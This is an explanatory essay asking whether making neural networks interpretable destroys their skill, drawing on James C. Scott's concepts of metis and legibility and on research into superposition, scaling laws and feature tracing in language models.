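# Metis and machine skill: whether making neural networks legible destroys what they know how to do

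## What is metis, and how can making things legible destroy it?

Metis is practical skill that people gain by doing a thing and cannot fully write down as rules. The word is ancient Greek and is usually translated as "cunning". Its present use in the social sciences comes largely from the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott (1998) argued that governments and large firms have repeatedly destroyed metis when they reorganised farms, forests, cities and workshops so that officials could understand them from a distance. He called the quality those officials wanted "legibility", meaning the degree to which an outsider can understand, record and check a thing.

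A similar worry arises about neural networks, the computer programs behind present-day artificial intelligence. A network learns to translate a sentence or recognise a face by training on examples, without anyone writing down the rules. The skill is stored in millions or billions of numbers that no one can read at a glance. Researchers, companies and regulators would like to make these systems legible too. To judge whether that would damage the skill or merely describe it, we need to know exactly what Scott claimed and how well his argument applies to networks.

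### Metis and techne

Scott takes the idea of metis from two French classicists, Marcel Detienne and Jean-Pierre Vernant, and explains it in chapter 9 of his book. His example is Odysseus, who repairs his ship, holds his crew together and repeatedly improvises his way out of trouble. Metis covers "a wide array of practical skills and acquired intelligence" for dealing with surroundings that keep changing. It matters most in situations that are similar but never identical, and that leave no time for calculation. Riding a bicycle is a simple example. A novice can't learn to ride from written instructions alone, because people learn the small corrections that keep a bicycle upright only by making them.

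Techne is technical knowledge that can be set out completely in explicit rules and taught from a manual. It breaks down into small logical steps that can each be checked, and it holds everywhere, just as ten times ten makes a hundred in any country. Scott's use of the term follows the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. The economist Stephen Marglin, from whom Scott borrowed much of the contrast, used "techne" for nearly what Scott means by metis. Rules of thumb lie between techne and metis. Scott compares them to grammar and metis to actual speech, because children talk long before they learn any grammar, and grammarians wrote their rules by studying people who could already talk.

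Scott's best-known illustration is the ship's pilot. A captain crosses the ocean using general navigation skills, but at a major port he hands the vessel to a local pilot who knows that harbour's tides, sandbars, reefs and traffic. Much of this knowledge would be useless in the next port. Scott then turns to the riverboat pilots in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. They had some rules of thumb about what a ripple on the surface might mean, but most of what they knew was a particular stretch of the river, at different seasons and water levels. The example shows that the pilots' knowledge was local, but not quite that nobody could have written it down, since a good chart can mark a reef. A chart can't, however, record what changes between one voyage and the next, or supply the judgement needed to cope with it.

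The work-to-rule strike shows a similar gap. Employees follow every regulation to the letter and do nothing more, and production slows drastically. Scott cites a long dispute at Caterpillar, the maker of heavy equipment, where workers went back to the engineers' specified procedures and dropped the quicker methods they had worked out on the job, knowing that the work would take longer and quality would fall. He concludes that formal order is always to some degree "parasitic" on informal practices that it does not recognise and could not create. The strike is good evidence that the written procedure left out something valuable. Scott also claims that such practices "could never be codified", but the strike cannot establish this, because a better engineer might have added the workers' methods to the manual.

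One of Scott's own stories, which he heard second-hand and which may have been embellished, points that way. Around 1900, a physician was diagnosing early syphilis with remarkable success. Laboratory tests confirmed his diagnoses, but he could not say what he was noticing. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for several weeks, until all three realised that he had been responding to a slight tremor of the eye. Doctors everywhere then learned to look for it. Scott uses the story to grant that an outsider can sometimes extract a skill from someone who cannot explain it, and nothing in the story suggests that the physician became worse at his job.

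Tacit knowledge is the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what someone knows but cannot fully tell. The physician's knowledge was tacit until his colleagues spotted the tremor, and a cyclist's knowledge of how to ride still is. Metis overlaps with tacit knowledge but is not identical to it, since a harbour pilot can tell an apprentice much of what he knows.

### The German forest

Scott's first example of how legibility does harm is scientific forestry, which developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800 as part of an effort to manage state finances more systematically. Wood was running short, and overcutting had damaged many of the old stands of oak and beech. Treasury officials wanted to know how much timber they could sell each year without exhausting the supply.

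So they recorded only what they needed for that purpose. Villagers took fodder, thatch, bedding, medicines, resin and firewood from the same woods, but the accounts listed just the volume of saleable timber and the money it would bring. One early surveyor, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, sent assistants walking abreast through a sample plot to tag every tree with a coloured nail, using a different colour for each of five sizes of tree. He then counted the nails left in their boxes to work out how many trees of each size the plot contained.

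Mathematicians then calculated the wood in a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, for each size class, and checked their figures against real trunks. With these tables and some field tests, a forester could estimate the stock, growth and yield of an entire forest. The tables were accurate about what they measured, and compiling them had not yet harmed the forest.

The harm began when foresters replanted the woods to fit the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species (often to one), and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Norway spruce and Scotch pine replaced old forests in which about three-quarters of the species had been broadleaf. A large part of the attraction was that an inexperienced crew could now do the work by following a few standard rules.

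Clearing the underbrush and dead wood also removed the litter that nourished the soil and the insects, birds and mammals that helped to build it, none of which the tables had recorded. Villagers felt the change quickly, because they lost their grazing and their medicines. But the timber figures were excellent at first. The first crop of spruce grew exceptionally well, apparently because it was living off soil that the old forest had built up. A crop could take eighty years to mature, so a forester might see only success in his whole career. Production began to decline with the second planting. Scott quotes an estimate that it fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Uniform stands were also more vulnerable to storms and to pests that specialised in spruce. German foresters eventually put up nesting boxes to replace the hollow trees and raised ant colonies, which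 local schoolchildren tended.

Scott offers the forest as a metaphor. It shows that people who rebuild a thing to match a simplified record can remove things it needs that the record omitted, and that the damage may take decades to appear. But fungi and beetles do not know how to do anything, so his account of Ethiopia is a better example of what happens to skill. In 1985 the military government there began moving peasants into standard villages on a large scale. A farmer in Tigray, in the north, planted fifteen crops a season on average, and knew for each variety when to sow it, how deep, and in which soil. When officials moved such a farmer to a distant settlement camp with a different ecology, he still had this knowledge, but nearly all of it was useless because it fitted only the place he had left. He arrived as an unskilled labourer who depended on the government for food.

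The attack on metis was more direct in factories. Frederick Taylor, the American founder of "scientific management", wanted managers to collect what workmen knew and reduce it to rules and formulae, so that planning would move from the workshop to the office. Scott admits that the results were often remarkably efficient. He also describes an attempt to run machine tools by numerical control, without skilled operators, and says it failed because nobody was left to adjust for a worn part or a slight change in the material. That judgment has not held up, since computer-controlled machine tools are now ordinary factory equipment, though people still set them up and watch over them.

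Officials sometimes change the thing they measure without redesigning it. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott describes the French tax on doors and windows. The number of openings was a good guide to the size of a house, and an assessor could count them from outside. Because their tax depended on this count, peasants built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible, which he says harmed rural health for more than a century.

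### Mixed planting and the limits of experiment

In chapter 8, Scott uses polyculture, the practice of growing several crops together in one field, to examine why trained scientists did not see what these schemes were throwing away. Some form of mixed planting was the norm on 80 percent of West Africa's farmland. Colonial agricultural officers there found as many as four crops in a single plot, saw this as backward, and campaigned for single crops in rows. But mixing crops had practical advantages. Tall plants shade short ones and break the wind. Grains and legumes draw nutrients from different depths, and a field that always has something growing in it loses less soil to the rain. A pest that lives on one plant does not have acres of it to feed on. A family with several crops is also less likely to go hungry when one of them fails.

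The officers' contempt was partly prejudice, but Scott thinks there was also a scientific obstacle. Experimenters isolate causes by changing one thing and holding everything else constant, which is hard to do in a mixed field. Four crops form six pairs that can help or hinder each other, and soil, rainfall and planting date add more variables. Researchers knew that certain combinations of grains and legumes were productive but knew little about why. They also had no agreed way to decide whether a field that gives 200 bushels of beans and 300 of maize is better than one that gives 300 of beans and 200 of maize. A comparison by market price could change from week to week, and a comparison by calories could give a different answer. Research therefore drifted towards single crops, which suited its methods.

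Scott says he is not qualified to judge whether polyculture is better, and that the answer would vary with the place and the farmer's goals. He argues that agronomists were wrong to dismiss the practice before testing it, but grants that farmers, who ran their own trials without proper controls, were liable to draw false conclusions. The evidence supports this modest position, since a practice can work well long before anybody can explain it. At the end of the chapter, Scott goes further and suggests that science may never fully understand some of these techniques. He offers much less support for this claim, mainly the difficulty of trials that vary one factor at a time and a comparison with the orbits of many planets. A system too complex for one kind of experiment may still be understood through another.

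### When legibility becomes a disaster

Scott says in his introduction that the administrative simplification of nature and society is, on its own, an unremarkable tool of modern government, which welfare programmes need as much as police states do. A full-scale disaster requires three more conditions. Planners must believe in what he calls high modernism, an uncritical confidence that experts can design a whole social order on scientific lines. An authoritarian state must be willing to force the design through. Civil society must be too weak to resist, as it often is after a war, a revolution or an economic collapse. His main examples of all four conditions together are Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement into villages in Tanzania and Ethiopia.

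The German forests fit this scheme rather loosely, because they ended in lost timber and poorer villagers, not famine. So the book makes two claims of different strength, one about slow damage from acting on a narrow record and one about catastrophe, and only the second requires a dictator. Anyone who applies Scott's argument to another subject should say which claim they are using.

Scott limits his argument in ways his admirers sometimes forget. He writes that he is not opposed to scientific knowledge or state simplification as such, and he credits them with public health programmes, social security and equality before the law. He also doesn't mourn every lost skill. Few people with matches and washing machines want to go back to making fire with flint or scrubbing clothes on a stone in the river. He quotes older Bugis sailors in Indonesia: "These days, with charts and compasses, *anyone*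 can steer." Guilds and master craftsmen had often guarded their metis as a monopoly, so writing it down let other people use it. New metis also keeps forming, and his example in 1998 was computer hacking.

### The critics

The economist Paul Seabright thought these qualifications did not go nearly far enough. In "The Aestheticising Vice", his review for the London Review of Books, he argued that Scott had combined two different arguments. The first, which Seabright found compelling, is that planners fail because they mistake a tidy appearance for a working order. The second is that all systematic plans based on simplification and generalisation are bound to fail. Seabright said this is either a truism, since every plan disappoints its keenest supporters, or the much bolder claim that the world would have been better off without such plans. Scott hints at the bolder claim but never quite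 asserts it.

Seabright's complaint is fair when it comes to forestry. He calls Scott "infuriatingly" coy about whether Germany would have done better with no scientific forestry at all, and Scott never says. Scott's own account partly supports Seabright. He writes that the old forests were already badly degraded, that planters first brought in spruce to revive them, and that the new plantations reversed the decline in the wood supply. The loss of 20 to 30 percent is a fall from the excellent first crop of spruce, so a forest could lose that much and still yield more timber than the exhausted woodland it replaced. But the villagers also suffered losses that no one recorded, and these are much of Scott's point.

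Seabright's larger objection is that high modernism often worked. He points to scientific agriculture, the falling share of humanity in extreme poverty, and the collapse of infant mortality, a collapse he attributes almost entirely to modern hygiene and public health. He thinks it absurd to put the troubles of scientific agriculture on a par with those of Soviet collectivisation. He also describes a couple with no experience of wine-making who followed two professors' advice to the letter in the Languedoc and made a wine that critics compared to the great growths of Bordeaux. A single anecdote proves little, but *Seeing Like a State* is also built from chosen cases. The political scientist David Laitin complained in 1999 that a writer free to pick from the whole historical record can always find confirmation.

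Scott's text answers some of this. He says he is not defending traditional remedies against modern medical research. He reports that variolation, an old practice of infecting people with mild smallpox to protect them, killed 1 to 3 percent of those who underwent it, while vaccination killed one in a thousand. In a note on the pesticide DDT, he concedes that the fall in malaria may have outweighed the ecological damage, but says this is beside the point. His objection is that the experiments behind DDT had no way of counting the damage. The fairest reading of the whole book seems to be that it is about what a method leaves out, not whether the gains exceed the losses. But Seabright is right that the rhetoric suggests the losses were greater. Scott opens the concluding chapter by calling the great high-modernist episodes, apparently all of them, "tragedies".

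A post on the Progress Forum, *a review of seeing like a state in six tweets*, makes the same objection using the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops associated with the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. The post says Scott ignores it, which is not quite accurate. He grants that the new varieties of wheat, rice and maize had an "enormous impact on yields", then turns to the irrigation, fertiliser and pesticide they needed and to farmers' growing dependence on outside specialists. But he never weighs the extra food against these drawbacks.

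Another reviewer, the economist J. Bradford DeLong, found the thesis familiar. His *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999) placed it at the end of the long campaign against central planning by Friedrich Hayek and other economists of the Austrian school. Scott had anticipated the comparison and distanced himself from the school. He agrees with Hayek that planners cannot foresee the future, but he argues that large-scale capitalism flattens local variety as thoroughly as any government does, except that for capitalists "simplification must pay". If he is right, demands for legibility can do damage even when they don't come from a state.

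In the week after Scott's death, Henry Farrell, a political scientist who admired him, published an essay called *High Modernism made our world* in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. Farrell found Scott's critique powerful but thought it lacked an alternative, since almost nobody, peasants included, wants to go back to a society that runs on peasant knowledge. He then considered whether large language models, the kind of neural network that produces text, are techne or metis, a question Scott had not faced. These models simplify the writing they learn from, but they are not rules or anything like rules. Farrell therefore concluded that they are not techne, "even if they are not metis either", and left open whether they would ease or worsen the problems in Scott's book.

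### What is inside a neural network

To see why Farrell hesitated one needs a few terms. A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Each unit, or neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the inputs, and the w's are the weights, the numbers that the network learns in training. The constant b is also learned, and people usually count it among the weights. The result, a, is an activation, which feeds into further units. Activations change with the input, while weights stay the same unless somebody retrains the network.

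Training usually starts from random weights. A program runs the network on examples and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. A language model learns in this way to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its loss on each word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that word. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in ten gives about 2.3.

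Nobody tells the network how to reduce the loss. The finished weights hold whatever worked, and individual neurons seldom have a clear meaning, partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Interpretability research tries to work out what the weights and activations are doing, such as which part of a network carries out a given behaviour, or which property of the input a pattern of activations represents. Many language models also produce more readable evidence, the intermediate text they write before answering, which researchers call the chain of thought. This text looks like an explanation, but it may not match the underlying computation.

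### Four demands for legibility

People who call for legible AI may want quite different things, some of which put a network's skill at more risk than others.

Reading a finished network means analysing its weights and activations after training without changing the weights. Beckmann similarly used nails to count the trees in a forest without replanting it. The analysis may be incomplete or wrong, and may mislead people who rely on it, but the network can still do everything it could do before.

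Training a network to be readable means constraining it while it learns so that its parts are simple enough for people to follow. This parallels the replanted forest, because the constraint changes what the network becomes. Any damage should show up as a higher loss or worse performance on some task, provided that someone measures the right task.

Requiring a model to explain itself means it must give its reasons in words, or a solution that someone else can check step by step. The physician who could recognize syphilis by sight could not have met this requirement, though his diagnoses were correct. A hospital that accepted only the diagnoses he could justify would have lost the rest of his correct diagnoses.

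Engineers act on a reading when they edit a network, retrain it or decide whether to release it because of an analysis. An analysis that was harmless as a description can then change the network, much as the French assessor's count changed how people built houses once a tax depended on it.

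## Where does a neural network keep its skill?

A network's skill is in its weights, but a large model has billions of them, and it is hard to tell which do what. The network would be easiest to read if each neuron responded to only one thing, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some neurons in image-recognition networks do this, but they seem to be rare in large language models. The reason they are rare affects what would be lost by making a network readable.

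### Directions instead of neurons

In a distributed representation, many neurons together represent each thing, and each neuron helps to represent many things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, dates the idea to at least 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn such representations from examples.

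How widely a skill is spread can vary with the model's size. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that became active on French text and switched one off. This raised the loss by 8 percent in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2 percent in a model with 6.9 billion. So a neuron can detect French reliably while most of a model's ability to handle French lies elsewhere.

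Researchers therefore look for directions. If a layer has m neurons, their activations on a given input form a list of m numbers, which one can picture as a point in m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being written in French, and the usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction in this space. When several features are present, their directions add up:

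h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Here h is the list of activations, W₁ is the direction of feature 1, and x₁ is the strength of that feature in the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the origin of the current account, gives a reason to expect this format. A neuron computes a weighted sum, so one in the next layer can pick out any one direction in a single step, which it could not do with a more complicated code.

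The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, which lets in too much, and as any property that people can understand, which leaves out whatever a network has discovered and people have not. They chose, without much conviction, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. It also assumes that a large enough network would be readable, which is part of what we want to find out. Barez and colleagues propose a more testable standard, that a feature should predict the presence of a concept and that changing the feature should change the model's behaviour.

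Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. This can happen simply because of the directions in which a network represents features. Suppose two neurons represent two features as directions at right angles to each other, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating the axes to line up with the features gives one neuron per feature and loses no information. Separating features is harder when there are more of them than neurons.

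### Superposition

Superposition, the overlapping of feature directions, is a way to fit the extra features in. Others had suggested the idea before, but Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in networks small enough to analyse. They made up inputs with n features. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze these n numbers into a smaller number, m, and then recover them:

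h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W, a table of weights, is the direction of one feature. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the same direction it used to write it. b is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduced the squared difference between x and x′, with some features counting for more than others.

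With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were rarer. When the features were always present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however rare the features were.

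Storing a feature lowers the loss, but overlap between features raises it, because a feature that is present makes those it overlaps with look slightly present too. Elhage and colleagues call this false signal "interference". Without the ReLU, the harm from interference always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. With the ReLU, negative interference does no harm as long as only one feature is present, since the ReLU sets it to zero. Serious errors then occur only when two or more features are present at once, which seldom happens if each one is rare.

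Large layers have far more room for this than a flat plane does. Only m directions can be exactly at right angles in m dimensions, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, studied layers from which fixed weights must be able to read every feature. They showed that for n features, of which at most k are present at once, a width proportional to k² log n is enough, and that no arrangement can do much better. Squaring the number of features doubles the width needed, while doubling the number present at once roughly quadruples it. This suits language, because a sentence expresses very few of the concepts that a model might need. But the result is for the best possible arrangement, which training may not find.

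### Three features in two neurons

One can work a small case by hand. Take three features that are either on (1) or off (0), each on with probability p independently of the others, and a layer with two neurons. Give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two, and set b to zero. Elhage and colleagues found triangles like this among the arrangements that training produced. As pairs of activations, the directions are:

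W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron responds to all three features and the second to two of them, so both are polysemantic. A reading along W₁ is 1 if feature 1 is on and 0 if it is off, minus one half for each other feature that is on. The ReLU then sets negative readings to 0.

| Features on | Probability | Example input | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
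| None | (1 − p)³ | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| One | 3p(1 − p)² | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Two | 3p²(1 − p) | (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | ½ |
| Three | p³ | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

When one feature is on, the network recovers it exactly. When two are on, it recovers each at half strength. When three are on, their directions add up to zero, so the layer looks the same as when none are on. Shi and colleagues discuss the same arrangement and note that no decoder could tell these two cases apart. Multiplying each case's squared error by its probability and adding the results gives an expected squared error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

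A readable design for the same two neurons assigns one to feature 1, the other to feature 2, and none to feature 3. Its error on feature 3 is lowest if it always outputs p, the feature's average value, which gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p). Elhage and colleagues found that their networks did much the same, using b to supply the average of any feature they did not represent.

At p = 0.05 the shared design has an error of 0.0039 and the readable design an error of 0.0475, about twelve times as much. The shared design's advantage shrinks as the features become more common. At p = 1/3 both errors are 2/9, and above that the readable design has the lower error. A compromise design gives one feature its own neuron and puts the other two on the second neuron in opposite directions. Its error is 2p², which also equals 2/9 at p = 1/3 and lies between the other two everywhere else.

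Adding a third neuron gives each feature its own, so anyone can read the layer, and the error is zero whatever p is. In this toy model, then, making the layer readable reduces its skill only if the layer can't be widened. Feature 3 was unreadable before because the layer had no room to store it separately.

The shared design can also make a network easier to attack, which average error doesn't measure. An attacker can choose an input that slightly changes many overlapping features at once, so that their small interferences add up to a false reading. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Stevinson and colleagues in which the layer was wide enough to give every class of input its own dimension, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Extra width can therefore make a network harder to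 attack as well as easier to read.

### Superposition and capability in large models

The best evidence that superposition matters to models people use, and not only to a toy with three features, comes from scaling laws, the regular pattern by which a language model's loss falls as the model grows. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained versions of Elhage and colleagues' network with as many as 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others, varying a setting that controls how many features the network stores. With weak superposition, the network stored the most frequent features cleanly and ignored the rest, while strong superposition let it store all of them with overlaps. Among networks of the same width, those with stronger superposition had lower losses.

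Strong superposition also made the benefit of extra width predictable. Over a wide range of feature frequencies, the loss was inversely proportional to the width, so doubling the width halved the loss. This is because the loss depends on the squared overlaps between directions, and when many directions share m dimensions, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. Under weak superposition, the loss depended instead on how common the ignored features were.

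Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion weights. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell in proportion to 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04). They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from the published scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. Both exponents are slightly below the predicted value of 1.

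This is good evidence of a connection, but it doesn't show that superposition causes the whole pattern. Liu and colleagues treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and measured overlaps only in the model's last table of weights, which turns activations into a score for every token. A model with more than fifty thousand tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions must have overlaps there, whatever happens in its other layers. Larger models tend to be deeper as well as wider, and Liu and colleagues accept that some of the loss must come from what the layers do with the features.

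Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, tried to separate these effects. They write the loss as:

L = A/τ^(1/3) + B/m + C/ℓ + L₀

Here τ measures the amount of training, m is the width and ℓ is the number of layers. L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, because language is not fully predictable. A, B and C are constants that depend on the data and the design. With the exponents set in advance, the formula fits published results for the Pythia and Chinchilla models well, although the Pythia models cover too narrow a range of sizes to test the width and depth terms strictly. For a model that makes the best use of a given amount of computing, the formula's training, width and depth terms make up the avoidable loss in the ratio 3:2:1. If this is right, and if the width term does come from overlap among features, that overlap causes about a third of such a model's avoidable loss.

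Giving every feature its own neuron would require a wider network, with many more weights. A language model of this kind has roughly 12m²ℓ weights, where m is its width and ℓ is its number of layers, so making it ten times as wide with the same number of layers gives it a hundred times as many weights. Nobody knows how many features a large model stores, so nobody knows how wide it would need to be.

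Making a network legible may sacrifice less of its skill if most of its weights are zero. Shi and colleagues report experiments in which Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into a larger number of sparser ones, while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. On small logic tasks, the neurons became less polysemantic and the networks more accurate. Splitting also improved several kinds of classifier. Splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well, which suggests that having more neurons mattered more than sorting features carefully among them. Language models are a harder test. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most weights set to zero. They found that sparser weights made a model of a given size more readable but less capable, though the trade-off was milder in larger models.

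### Computing with shared neurons

In these toy models, the network only has to store features and reproduce them. A skill also requires computing new features from old ones, for example by combining "this is Python code" with "a bracket is still open" to predict the next character. Theorists study a very simple version of this, in which each new feature is the logical AND of two old ones, meaning it is on only when both are.

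Hänni and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how a layer can compute far more ANDs than it has neurons. Their design connects each neuron to a random selection of the inputs and gives it a constant of −1, so that it becomes active only when at least two of its inputs are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both A and B tests whether both are on. Other pairs activate some of the same neurons, but the average stays close to the right answer if few inputs are on at once. No single neuron is responsible for any particular AND. The method is guaranteed to work only in very large networks. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million inputs one of the width formulas comes to about 25 billion neurons, before constant factors are included.

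Computing with features also takes many more neurons than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) considers a network design that can output a given set of d ANDs in any order, depending on its weights. There are d! possible orders, so the weights need about d log d bits to specify one. A network with a fixed number of layers of width m has only about m² weights, so if each weight has limited precision, d can be at most about m²/log m. This is still more than the number of neurons, but far below the exponential number of features that the same layer can store. The limit applies to a design that must handle every order, and one particular task may need far fewer weights. Still, the argument supports the view that the capacity for skill depends on the number of weights, while the neurons are more like a workspace.

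It is less clear that ordinary training finds shared solutions of this kind. Shi and colleagues follow a dispute that began when Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the other 50, so it seemed to be computing in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features together in the network's target outputs, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing.

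Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task without the mixing. Training on squared error again produced a network that handled half the features and dropped the rest, much like the readable design for three features. They then raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalises a few large errors more heavily than many small ones. This produced a shared code in which each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity onto the neurons belonging to another, the network's main output switched to the other feature in every pair they tried. So a network can learn to compute in superposition, but in this case it did so only when the loss heavily penalised dropping features.

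### Reasons for doubt

Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis. It predicts polysemantic neurons, but these can have other causes, such as rotated features. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with enough neurons for every feature and found polysemantic neurons anyway. The random starting weights had put several features on the same neuron, and training had left them there. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model arises by accident in this way and how much comes from having too few neurons. The answer would affect how much must be given up to make a network readable, since engineers could in principle undo accidental sharing without adding neurons or losing accuracy.

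Researchers may also be seeing features that are not really in the network. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) collected the inputs that most strongly activated each neuron and looked for a common theme. They found one about as often when they used random directions in place of neurons. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, devised a more demanding test using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few entries from a learned dictionary. They reasoned that if features are real, a small dictionary should contain the most common ones, and every larger dictionary should contain them too. They tried this on two large embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. About 70 percent of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 entries reappeared in all five larger dictionaries, the biggest of which had 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different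 collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features, compared with at most 15 percent for an older statistical method. The results make it less likely that the features are merely artifacts of sparse autoencoders, though about 30 percent of those in the small dictionary did not reappear in every larger one.

The assumption that every feature is a single straight direction has held up less well. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent days, months and years as circles, each lying in a two-dimensional plane. Replacing the activations in such a plane changed the models' answers on two sets of simple questions, so the models seem to use it. This interpretation is disputed, because several ordinary features that tend to occur together can also form a circle when a network squeezes them into one layer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a count that varies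 along a curve. A dictionary of directions can cover a curve only by cutting it into pieces, so it lists several features where the network has one quantity. Barez and colleagues conclude that the one-direction view is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. However, a circle of seven days is hardly more difficult to describe than a direction, so these cases are stronger evidence against one way of reading a network than against the possibility of reading it.

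## Does a network's skill resemble metis?

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous number of passages, and a river pilot learns by taking boats down the same river year after year. Both deal with cases that are similar but not identical, which is where Scott thought metis mattered most. Neither ends up with a set of rules that would let a beginner do the job. People judge both by results. Shipowners cared whether the pilot kept off the sandbars, and developers check a network's answers on examples that were not in its training data.

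In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) compares training to apprenticeship as part of an argument that a model's valuable skill is the part nobody can turn into rules. An apprentice watches the master, tries the work himself and hears that he has got it wrong. A network processes text and makes a prediction, and the training program then corrects its weights. But the master's correction is about how the work went, while the basic training of a language model measures only how well it predicted what somebody wrote. A model could therefore become excellent at predicting pilots' memoirs without ever steering a boat.

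### A skill that comes as a file

Most of what a language model learns comes from writing. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* describes such models as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, which became possible once the internet had made so much of that information machine-readable. The farmer in Tigray knew when to sow each of his crops, but a model can learn this only if somebody recorded it. Systems that also learn by trial and error differ less from the farmer. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned partly from records of expert games and partly by playing against itself, which is practice in the ordinary sense.

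A model's weights usually stop changing when training ends, though the model can adjust to what a user tells it during a conversation. Twain's pilots had to keep relearning the river as it moved, whereas a model relies on what it learned in training unless somebody supplies newer information. The same weights also serve people in many countries at once, while a harbour pilot serves one port.

The largest difference is that a network's skill is stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can copy the skill exactly in minutes, which no pilot could do with his own knowledge. They can also read every weight, record every activation, and run the same input again with just one of those numbers changed. Having access to all the numbers is far from understanding them, but no one has ever had comparable access to a human expert's skill.

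Because networks can be copied, much of the political side of Scott's argument also doesn't apply to them. Horning's essay *The slovenly wilderness* quotes Scott as saying that local knowledge is "all but unappropriable" because it is dispersed and relatively autonomous. Peasants and craftsmen could bargain with what they knew because the landlord or factory owner did not know it. A company already owns the weights of a commercial model and can copy them, sell access to them or switch the model off. So a network's skill resembles metis in how it forms and in how badly rules capture it, but it is easier to transfer than the skill described in any manual.

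### Two meanings of "tacit"

Calling a skill tacit can mean that the person who has it cannot explain it, or that nobody can. The physician's skill at recognising syphilis was tacit only in the first sense, because his colleagues eventually worked out what he was seeing. The difference matters even more for a network, because its own explanations and its activations are separate kinds of evidence.

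For example, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model the company released in 2024, answers "36+59=". They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal calculations using features that are seldom active and therefore easier to label. They worked out what each feature did by plotting its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Then they followed how one feature influenced another and tested the main links by changing features in the model itself.

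The model adds 36 and 59 by several routes at once. One route estimates the size of the answer. Features that respond to numbers of roughly the right size feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds another for "the sum is near 92". A separate route finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a "lookup" feature for that pair of digits, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. A third route, of medium precision, helps narrow down the size. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5, without the model ever carrying a 1.

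Suppressing the features for the final 6 disabled the last-digit route but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers had found real parts of the mechanism, but not all of it.

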